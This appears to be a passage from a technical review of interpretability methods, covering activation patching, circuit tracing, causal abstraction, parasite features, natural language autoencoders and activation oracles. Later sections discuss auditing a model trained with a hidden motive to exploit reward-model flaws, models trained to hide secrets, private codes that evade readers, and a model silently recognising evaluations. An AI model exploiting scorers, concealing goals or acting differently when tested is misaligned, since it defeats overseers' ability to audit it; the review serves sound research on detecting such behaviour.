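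*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) and by Rushing and Nanda (2024) which suggests that language models can compensate for ablated components, a behaviour known as self-repair. Sutter, Yao and colleagues conclude that a small loss of accuracy does not fully establish that a component is unused. Self-repair is less of a threat to findings that an ablation changes the output, since the change occurs despite any compensation, though it may be smaller than the component's normal contribution.

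### What to put in place of an activation

The replacement value can also decide the verdict. Suppose half of all sentences mention a city, and the researcher replaces both units at once in the redundant network while it reads about Paris:

| Replacement | Values inserted for $(u_1,u_2)$ | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Each unit's average | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Both values from one random sentence | (0, 0) or (1, 1) | 0.5 |
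| Values from two separate random sentences | Any combination of 0 and 1 | 0.75 |

The two units seem irrelevant even when both are set to their averages. The resulting pair, (0.5, 0.5), never occurs in a normal run, and the network happens to treat it as a city. Zero is a natural value in this example, but it would be unusual for a neuron whose activation usually stays near 5.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching individual coordinates almost always produces unnatural activations eventually. For example, suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. Copying the first coordinate of the activation $c+(r,0)$ into the activation $c+(0,r)$ gives $c+(r,r)$, which is $r\sqrt2$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Only regions that are boxes with sides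 parallel to the axes avoid this.

In practical tests, three methods all moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and swapping learned subspaces.

This need not invalidate a result. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $v$ with $Wv=0$ doesn't change what that layer computes. Some changes alter an intermediate layer but cancel out before the output, so they don't affect a claim about the output but make a claim about that layer misleading. An unnatural activation is more worrying when it triggers a pathway the network doesn't normally use on such inputs and still produces the predicted answer. Grant and colleagues reduced the divergence by penalizing it when learning which subspace to swap. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the intervention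 remained just as accurate, which suggests that its success had not depended on the divergence.

Patching also requires a second input, and the way it differs from the original limits what the test can detect. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", a good model predicts "Juana". If the researcher changes only the second "Kristi" to "Juana", a component that stores the first two names has the same value in both runs, so patching it does nothing. If the researcher replaces all the names, patching that component can change the answer. The researcher can instead corrupt the input with random noise, but this can itself produce unnatural activations. According to Grant and colleagues, Zhang and Nanda (2024) found indirect evidence of this in attention patterns.

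How much a component seems to matter also depends on the metric. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and the right one leads by a score of 6, to which two components contribute 3 each. The probability of the right token is $1/(1+e^{-6})$, or 99.8%. Removing either component halves the lead but lowers the probability only to 95.3%, and the model still gives the right answer. Removing both lowers it to 50%. Each component accounts for half of the lead, but neither seems to matter alone if we measure accuracy. The same was true of the redundant city units, although here the components' contributions add up.

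Small choices like these have affected published circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Miller and colleagues that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to apparently minor details of how researchers ablate. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report the replacement value, the inputs and the metric with it.

### Patching a direction through a dormant pathway

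Researchers who expect features to be directions patch a direction instead of a neuron. With a base activation $h_b$, a source activation $h_s$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h' = h_b + \big[(h_s-h_b)\cdot v\big]\,v .$$

Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed that this can succeed even when the network doesn't use the direction. As a minimal example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is $-1$ or $1$ depending on some property of the input, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every natural input, but would flip the output if it rose above 0.5. Let $h_b=(-1,0)$ and $h_s=(1,0)$.

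Patching the first coordinate gives $(1,0)$, which has no effect because the output doesn't depend on that coordinate. Patching the second has no effect either, because it is 0 in both activations. But patching along $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ flips the output. The difference $(2,0)$ has a dot product of $\sqrt2$ with $v$, so the patch adds $(1,1)$ and produces $(0,1)$, whose second coordinate is above 0.5. The researcher seems to have found the direction that carries the property, although the property never affects the output in a normal run.

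Makelov and colleagues called such results interpretability illusions and considered them unfaithful because they depend on a part of the activation that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that a faithful direction can also overlap with that part. For example, a network might write a property along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ while the next layer reads only the second coordinate. The first coordinate is then part of the real representation even though the next layer ignores it, and patching along that direction is legitimate.

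This reply is right about the geometry, so overlap with an ignored direction is not enough to diagnose an illusion. But a researcher can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the second coordinate varies with the property on natural inputs. It does in the legitimate case, whereas in the illusion it stays at 0 until someone patches it.

### Circuit tracing with a replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trace circuits through a replacement model instead of ablating a network's own components. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the outputs of MLP layers from the residual stream. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When the transcoder replaced its MLPs, an 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test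 excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident.

To study a single prompt, they build a closer copy. They add the transcoder's errors back in as constants, and they freeze the attention patterns and the divisors used in rescaling at their values from the original run. The input to any feature $t$, before its threshold, is then a plain sum over earlier features, token vectors and error terms,

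$$\text{input}_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of its connection to $t$. These terms become the arrows of a graph, which the researchers prune to about a tenth of its nodes. The copy reproduces the model's activations and outputs on the prompt exactly, but this is no evidence that the graph is right, because the error terms guarantee it.

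Ameisen and colleagues are unusually open about their method's assumptions. Because the method freezes attention patterns, its graphs can trace which information moved between tokens but not why. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph attributed the answer "B" to a feature that fires on tokens after "(B)" and omitted the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct. They describe the graphs as essentially useless in many cases like this one.

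The error terms affect later features, but the graph does not show what causes them. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what led the model to refuse.

The graph also includes only active features, which assumes that inactive ones don't help explain the output. Ameisen and colleagues found a counterexample in features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. An explanation of why a model answers a question about Michael Jordan has to include these inactive features. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

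Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a preliminary example of a feature that is active on a prompt but does not affect the answer. Two features in a model both seemed to represent green, and both fired on a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing. But when the question was about the hexadecimal code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. An ablation that has no effect on one prompt therefore does not show that the feature is unused in general.

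The largest assumption is that the replacement model works in the same way as the original. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes to both models and compared the effects. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded in later layers, especially in the size of the effects. For pairs of features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of an ablation in the original model.

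These results support using the graphs to generate hypotheses, particularly about short chains of steps. Ameisen and colleagues confirmed most of the specific mechanisms in their case studies by intervening on the original model, but the tests were lenient. They usually changed several features at once, checked whether the effects went in the expected direction, and used the layer where the effect was largest.

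### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

Circuit tracing searches a network for a mechanism, while causal abstraction starts with a proposed algorithm and tests whether interventions on it have the same effects as matching interventions on the network.

In a task with four objects, the answer is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One algorithm computes a variable $V$ for whether the first pair matches and a second variable for whether the last pair does, then checks whether the two variables are equal. On the base input circle, circle, star, square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the base input but gives $V$ its value from a source input. If the first pair doesn't match in the source input, the answer changes to "true", because both variables are now false.

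To do the same in the network, a researcher needs to know which part of an activation corresponds to $V$. An alignment map $\varphi$ is a reversible function that rewrites an activation $h$ as new coordinates, some of which, $z_V$, stand for $V$. The researcher swaps these and converts back:

$$h'=\varphi^{-1}\big(z_V(\text{source}),\;z_{\text{rest}}(\text{base})\big).$$

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs, usually held out from training, for which the network's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's. If IIA is 100% for every variable and combination of inputs, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, at least for values that real inputs can produce.

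Choosing $\varphi$ means assuming something about how the network encodes the variables. If $\varphi$ leaves the activation unchanged, the variables must sit in separate sets of neurons. If $\varphi$ is a rotation, they can sit in any perpendicular subspaces, consistent with the linear representation hypothesis. The standard method, distributed alignment search, keeps the network fixed and trains a rotation to make the swaps give the algorithm's answers.

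### Why unrestricted maps can align any algorithm with any network

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example of what a more flexible map can do. A circuit computes two values, $D_1$ and $D_2$. $D_1$ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise. $D_2$ is the final answer, computed in one step from all four objects. The output copies $D_2$, and nothing uses $D_1$.

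Now let $B$ be 1 if $D_1=D_2$ and 0 otherwise. On every input, $B$ equals 1 exactly when the second pair matches. Because $(D_1,B)$ is a reversible recoding of $(D_1,D_2)$, it qualifies as an alignment map. In the new coordinates, the output depends on whether $D_1$ and $B$ agree, so the circuit appears to compare two separate results. Changing $D_1$ directly in the original circuit would not affect the output. Changing $D_1$ in the new coordinates while keeping $B$ fixed does affect it, because the conversion back computes the new answer and writes it to $D_2$, from which the output is copied.

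Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a map can do this in general. If the map may be any reversible function on each layer, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that satisfies five premises:

| Premise | What it requires | Is it realistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | Someone could list all possible inputs, even if the list never ended | Yes for text and digital images |
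| Distinct activations | At every layer, different inputs give different activations | Almost certain for transformers with random weights, if numbers have unlimited precision |
| Reachable outputs | From every layer, some activation produces each possible answer as the clear winner | Usually in practice, though some architectures can rule out some tokens |
| Enough room | The network can give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer | Yes for small algorithms and large networks |
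| Correct answers | The network solves the task on every input | Researchers usually study tasks the network can do |

The proof constructs the map almost like a lookup table. Since each activation identifies its input, the map can make every new coordinate a number that encodes the entire input. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. After a swap, the coordinate for the variable identifies the source input and the remaining coordinates identify the base input, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer.

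No single input produces such a mixture of codes, so the map can convert the mixture back into any activation that gives this answer. The premise about reachable outputs guarantees that such an activation exists, and there are enough of them to keep the map reversible. Without an intervention, the map returns the original activation and the network answers correctly by itself.

The theorem establishes that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can find it from limited data. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore trained flexible nonlinear maps on real networks. In a small network that had learned the matching task, they tested the algorithm with two separate judgements. Rotations achieved much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones, while nonlinear maps achieved close to perfect IIA in every layer. Whether the third layer still appears to hold the two judgements therefore depends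 on the choice of map. The most complex map exceeded 80% IIA even when the network's weights were random.

They also tested Pythia language models on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. The algorithm determines which of the two names appears again as the giver, then outputs the other. Nonlinear maps achieved near-perfect IIA in models with random weights at all four sizes. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. These models violate the premise about correct answers, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The result is in one respect more troubling than the theorem, because the models could not do the task and the trained maps must therefore have supplied much of the computation.

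Even the nonlinear maps failed for one algorithm for the matching task, which simply stores the first object. They stayed near 50%, about what guessing would achieve. Sutter, Minder and colleagues attribute this to the maps' limited capacity, because the same type of map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly.

The other result comes from a test with new names, whereas the main Pythia experiment had used new sentences but repeated the names. On these new names, the map for a random model with 410 million parameters failed. For the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. This test therefore distinguished a model that could do the task from one that could not, which the original test had failed to do.

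### Linear maps can also mislead

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found that allowing only linear maps is not enough. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, and a plausible algorithm for it has a variable for carrying the one. For example, 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so swapping in the second sum's carry should change the first answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not reliably produce such changes, but a slightly more flexible map, which also allowed any reversible linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, was much more successful on held-out sums.

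The extra flexibility removes a limit on how far an intervention can move the activation. Suppose one coordinate is $-1$ or $1$ depending on whether there is a carry, and a separate coordinate controls the answer. Patching along a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the first coordinate moves the second by $2\cos\theta\sin\theta=\sin2\theta$, which is never more than 1. A general linear map can read the first coordinate and write along $(1,k)$ for any $k$, so it can move the second by $2k$. Reading and writing directions can differ for good reason, as they did for cats and happiness, but the same freedom lets a map connect information in the network to an output that this information doesn't control. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

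To check whether the carry variable was a parasite, they moved activations within the plane found with the map. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but moving activations along the perpendicular diagonal changed the answer by 10. Subject-verb number agreement was a genuine case. There, the two directions were not perpendicular, and sentences with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced the matching verb forms.

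Perpendicular directions alone do not rule out that the carry information affects the answer, because later layers might read it and change the answer accordingly. If they did, deleting the plane should make addition less accurate, but accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random planes. Self-repair could have hidden a larger effect. It is harder to dismiss a further experiment, in which the researchers could use the same carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10, since such changes have nothing to do with carrying.

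The direction that controls the answer here can be active in ordinary runs, unlike the dormant coordinate in the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. The patched activation can therefore be one that the model would normally produce for a different input, so keeping patched activations close to the natural distribution may not prevent parasites.

### Which maps count as evidence of implementation

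Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) raised a similar problem in philosophy. They argued that if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, claims that an object implements a computation become trivial. A common reply was that the mapping must also preserve causes and effects. Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem by Sutter, Minder and colleagues is a stronger version of the argument, because its maps already meet this requirement.

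They respond by separating implementation from explanation. On their account, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps, even if that class is unrestricted, because someone who has the map can make the network behave as the algorithm would under any change to the algorithm's variables. But they don't think every such claim explains much. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by making two separate judgements, we expect the child to cope when the faces are replaced with arrows. A map based on parts that the system uses might give us reason to expect this kind of generalization, but a contrived map does not.

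Geiger and colleagues also find it somewhat reassuring that the contrived maps are hard to learn. But this difficulty applies only to the algorithm that stores the first object. Sutter, Minder and colleagues did learn successful maps for the other algorithms in the main experiments, including for networks with random weights.

The emphasis on new inputs is justified, because testing on new names revealed the flaw in the map for the random Pythia model. But Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave open which maps to permit, and expect the answer to vary between systems and tasks. Their advice to prefer parts that the system itself uses is hard to follow, because finding those parts is usually the purpose of the analysis.

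Testing predictions on new inputs may not expose parasites either. The direction that registers a carry and the direction that changes the answer both exist in Llama-3.1-8B. If both remain when the sums are worded differently, a map connecting them will still work, and the false explanation will pass the test. To rule this out, a researcher also needs evidence that the network makes the connection on its own. One way to get it is to delete the carry information, while holding possible backups at their normal values, and check whether the model's own answers become wrong.

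## Assumptions in explaining activations in words

With causal abstraction, a researcher must propose an algorithm before testing whether the network implements it. Some newer methods skip that step by training a language model to read another model's activations and describe them in English. (Automated descriptions of neurons are less direct, because the describing model sees only the texts that activate the neuron.) To read the output as a transcript of the model's thoughts, one must assume that a description that passes the method's own test is also true of the activation.

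### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known of these methods, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Chalnev independently developed a similar method, described in *Cycle-consistent activation oracles*. An NLA resembles an SAE, except that the code between the encoder and the decoder is English text. The encoder and decoder both start as copies of the model under study.

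The encoder, called the activation verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in the place where it would normally receive the vector for a token. The activation usually comes from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. A fixed prompt asks the verbalizer to describe the vector, and it writes a text $z$ of four or five short passages. The decoder, called the activation reconstructor, sees only this text and produces an estimate $\hat h(z)$ of the original activation. Training reduces the average squared error,

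$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\|h-\bar h\|^2}.$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation $\bar h$.

Untrained copies can't read activations, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activations, while the reconstructor learns to recover them more accurately. A penalty keeps the wording close to the style of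 the warm start. For three Claude models, FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a question about an activation instead of describing it freely. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of several models on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions concerned the system prompt (the developer's instructions) behind a conversation. Others asked whether a review was positive, or which words came just before or after the activation. To insert an activation $v$, the method scales it to the length of the oracle's own activation $a$ at a placeholder token and adds it:

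$$a' = a + \|a\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. When a model gave hints about a word it would never say, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For a secret instruction hidden in base64, the figures were 59% and 52%.

Anyone who uses an oracle assumes that a model trained on questions with known answers will also answer truthfully when nobody knows the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10%. An NLA needs no labelled answers after its warm start, and its user asks no question that could suggest an answer.

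### Reconstruction can succeed with false text

Nothing in the NLA's objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that no reconstruction score can certify what a reader learns from the text. A small example gives the idea. Let $\sigma$ swap the words "praise" and "complaint" wherever they occur, so that applying it twice changes nothing. Now build a second NLA that applies $\sigma$ to everything the verbalizer $V$ writes and again to everything the reconstructor $R$ reads:

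$$R\big(\sigma(\sigma(V(h)))\big) = R(V(h)).$$

The text now describes complaints as praise, but every reconstruction is the same as before, so the FVE is unchanged and cannot be used to detect the swap. The warm start makes such a blatant swap unlikely in practice.

An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* came surprisingly close to this. It compared two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one with a normal warm start and one warm-started on deliberately false statements that Claude wrote about each text. After reinforcement learning, the normal NLA had an FVE of 0.70 and the second had 0.68, but a judge rated 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims as true of the text and only 0.7% of the second's. The second NLA's FVE may be this high partly because Claude nearly always quoted the last word correctly, even when told to lie. An NLA whose warm start described only the end of each text reached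 an FVE of 0.67.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) distinguishes identifying an activation from explaining what it does. Suppose the verbalizer writes that a state responds to words like "sorry", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be enough to identify the activation. The second describes what the activation does, and it raises the score only if it brings the reconstruction closer to the activation, whether or not it is true.

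True information can also go unrewarded. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) consider an activation that is equally likely to be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. The correct description "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But the remaining two still average to zero, so the best guess of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2 with or without the description.

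### Private codes

Training could produce a code between the verbalizer and reconstructor that people can't read. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while FVE rose. To look for subtler codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions from the finished NLAs, shuffled their points and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information doesn't depend on exact wording or order. But these tests could miss a code made of false statements, because paraphrasing and translation preserve their meaning.

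In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found such codes in a synthetic setting built from templates, where every fact was known. In all five standard runs, reconstruction came to depend on false wording. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output, the share of the coded claims that mattered to reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their influence.

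Denamganaï made a similar substitution for two NLAs that Anthropic released. For Qwen2.5-7B, an outside reconstructor was as good as the original at using the descriptions to recognise true accounts. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better in some tests, which suggests that its NLA relies partly on private conventions.

### Invented detail

Invention is much more common. Given a text about a musician's stage name and real name, one NLA that Lek and colleagues examined got the theme right but offered three different real names, all wrong. The same pattern appears in the NLA of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, the text supported 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details.

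Lek and colleagues studied four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. But another model could use the same descriptions to pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The descriptions clearly carry a lot of information, but readers can't trust individual sentences in them.

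A claim in an explanation may be true of the activation even if the text doesn't support it. For example, a model planning to end a line with "rabbit" represents the word before it appears. But if an explanation quotes a sentence that isn't in the text, the quotation is still an error.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments. They had some reason to hope it would fall, because deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. Dingeto's audit suggests why training does little to discourage false claims. Changing a specific claim to a false alternative noticeably worsened reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test is insensitive.

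Researchers can add a reward for accuracy to the training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) finished training with a short phase in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, although using the judge throughout training made them vague. The judge can only check claims against the text, so the improvement may not extend to claims about the model's reasoning.

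### What the describing model adds

The verbalizer is a full language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry most that it could draw inferences that go beyond the activation. Oracles have the same problem. Much of their training is in recovering nearby words, so an oracle can reconstruct the text and answer from that, as any reader could.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested this with 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a". Each phrase appeared in two solutions, one to a complete problem and one to a problem with information missing. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions of 53 phrases, and never identified what was missing. But when the researchers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's output. So oracles do read something from activations, but a correct answer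 doesn't show that the oracle did so in that case.

The describing model may also be able to answer without using the activations. The same study tested whether an oracle could reveal what Qwen was concealing about politically censored topics in China. An ordinary copy of Qwen given only the conversation did about as well on most prompts, and the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them.

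This complicates one of the NLA's best results. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive of exploiting known flaws in the system that scores its answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that automated auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data discovered the motive 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools. But the verbalizer began as a copy of that model, so its weights contained knowledge of the flaws. The auditors did discover the motive, but part of the answer may have come from the verbalizer's weights rather than the activations it was explaining.

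An oracle can also miss information that is present in the activations. *When activation oracles learn not to read* found that oracles built from a model trained to conceal a word rarely recovered that word. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for recurring themes, treat them as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. They followed this advice when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

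Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt's only apparent cue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses were still in the original language.

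In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and was relying on that. An attribution graph, the diagram produced by circuit tracing, showed a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighing one for the tool's result.

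The hardest case was determining whether the model believed it was being tested. The researchers counted a transcript as "aware" if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens indicated this belief. The share of aware transcripts exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test. Anthropic reports that the share was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in ordinary use of Claude.ai.

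Nobody can observe the belief directly, so the researchers tried to change it. Adding a steering vector for the concept of being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Making prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although several differences were within noise.

These checks make it very likely that the NLA detects something related to evaluation. Šekrst and Geld object that a state encoding artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. Their caution is supported by the only two "aware" transcripts among 50 from real coding sessions. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the topic alone could explain the result. Real users' questions that happen to look like exam questions would be a good test, because they separate the exam format from the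 model's belief that it is being evaluated.

### Descriptions without a traceable mechanism

A researcher can trace an SAE feature's activation back to a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that with an NLA, nobody can tell which part of $h$ led to which sentence. The objection is that an NLA therefore gives researchers prose from a second network, which is as opaque as the first, and no claim about the mechanism that they can check.

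The descriptions rarely state causes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours of two models and asked an AI agent whether a given change to the prompt would alter each one. The agent's predictions were no better with NLAs, oracles or SAEs than with the transcript alone. When the change did alter the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly named the change as a cause in only 0.6% of cases.

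The natural reply is that a hypothesis's source doesn't matter if other evidence confirms it. The faulty training data would have been just as real if someone had found it by guessing. This answers the objection for the language switching, but it also means the evidence came from the data, not the NLA. Šekrst and Geld add that independent confirmation is hardest to get for hidden goals and strategic deception, where auditors most want help.

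### Telling a true description from a fluent one

The most basic check is to give the describing model the text without the activation. If it does equally well, the description is no evidence that the method read anything internal. In a test of this kind, Bazzani and Mossing report that Qwen3-8B was usually better at judging a book's period, a blogger's age group or a writer's native language from NLA descriptions than from the text itself. The verbalizer may have made some of these inferences itself, but it conveyed something that the model couldn't report when asked.

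Descriptions should also help a reader reject accounts that are close to the truth but wrong. Denamganaï had judges rank a true account of a conversation against versions with one or two altered claims. A score of 0% matched judges given shuffled evidence, and 100% meant a perfect ranking. Judges given NLA descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, while judges given the transcript scored 92–100%. Judges could usually tell from a description which conversation it came from, so the NLAs would have scored much higher on a test with unrelated alternatives.

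For a claim about what a state does, Šekrst and Geld propose editing the claim and testing the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already done this in two examples. They reconstructed an activation from the original description and another from an edited one, took the difference $\Delta$, and added it to the model's activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|},$$

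where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting related words changed the planned rhyme about half the time. This might only show that text about mice makes a model write "mouse". In the other example, the prompt asked for an odd number but offered a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

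That is better evidence, but an added vector can act like a new instruction or create a connection the model doesn't normally use, as with parasite features. A stronger test would also remove the described state and check that the behaviour disappears.

When researchers can rerun the model, they can sometimes establish the cause and then check whether the description includes it. Denamganaï put misleading hints in multiple-choice questions, then reran each question without its hint to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges could recover little of its influence from them.

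## Identifiability: whether the evidence singles out one explanation

An NLA that swapped "praise" and "complaint" in everything it wrote and read would reconstruct activations as well as before, so its score doesn't show which of two opposite descriptions is correct. The explanation is therefore not identifiable. In the notation for surrogates, an explanation is identifiable if exactly one member of the allowed class $\mathcal{E}$ reaches the lowest possible risk $L_\mu$, ignoring differences that the researcher has declared harmless in advance, such as the order in which a dictionary lists its directions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that identifiability depends on the choice of questions, allowed explanations and discrepancy as well as on the network, so the same network can have an identifiable explanation under one choice but not another.

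### A perfect fit can leave the question open

Suppose two neurons, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have equal activations on every input in a dataset, and the network's output $y$ always equals that shared value. Then $y=ax_1+bx_2$ fits perfectly for every pair of weights with $a+b=1$, including $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(3,-2)$. Noise doesn't cause this ambiguity, and more inputs on which the two activations are equal won't reduce it.

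Misspecification is a different problem. If someone fits a straight line to points spread evenly along the parabola $y=x^2$ between $-1$ and $1$, exactly one line fits best, the flat one at height $1/3$, but it still fits badly.

Narrow error bars don't establish identifiability. A fitting procedure that penalizes large weights will return $(0.5,0.5)$ every time, with almost no uncertainty, even if the network uses only $x_1$.

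### Every explanation of a very small network

The logical function XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One way to compute it is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if only the first check is true. Another is to check whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, then output 1 if either check is true.

| A | B | At least one | Both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
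|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two arrangements produce the same outputs but different intermediate values, so looking inside the network might tell them apart. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's usual criteria are strict enough to do this. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

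The first of their two strategies was to find a circuit and then interpret it. They kept every subnetwork that computed XOR perfectly by itself, then looked for ways to label its neurons with logic gates consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 85 such circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations.

The other strategy starts from an algorithm and searches for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms, looking for groups of neurons on which interchange interventions always had the predicted effect (an IIA of 100%). They found 159 such alignments, including some for each algorithm, not counting those contained in others. The criteria therefore did not determine which algorithm the network runs or where it runs it.

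An example in their appendix shows how one neuron can receive two labels. In one circuit, the activations of two first-layer neurons are highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. A logic gate outputs only two values, so the researcher must choose a cut-off. Each neuron computes "neither" if the cut-off is high and "not both" if it is low. Half of this circuit's 24 labellings assign "not both" to the first neuron and "neither" to the second, and the other half do the reverse.

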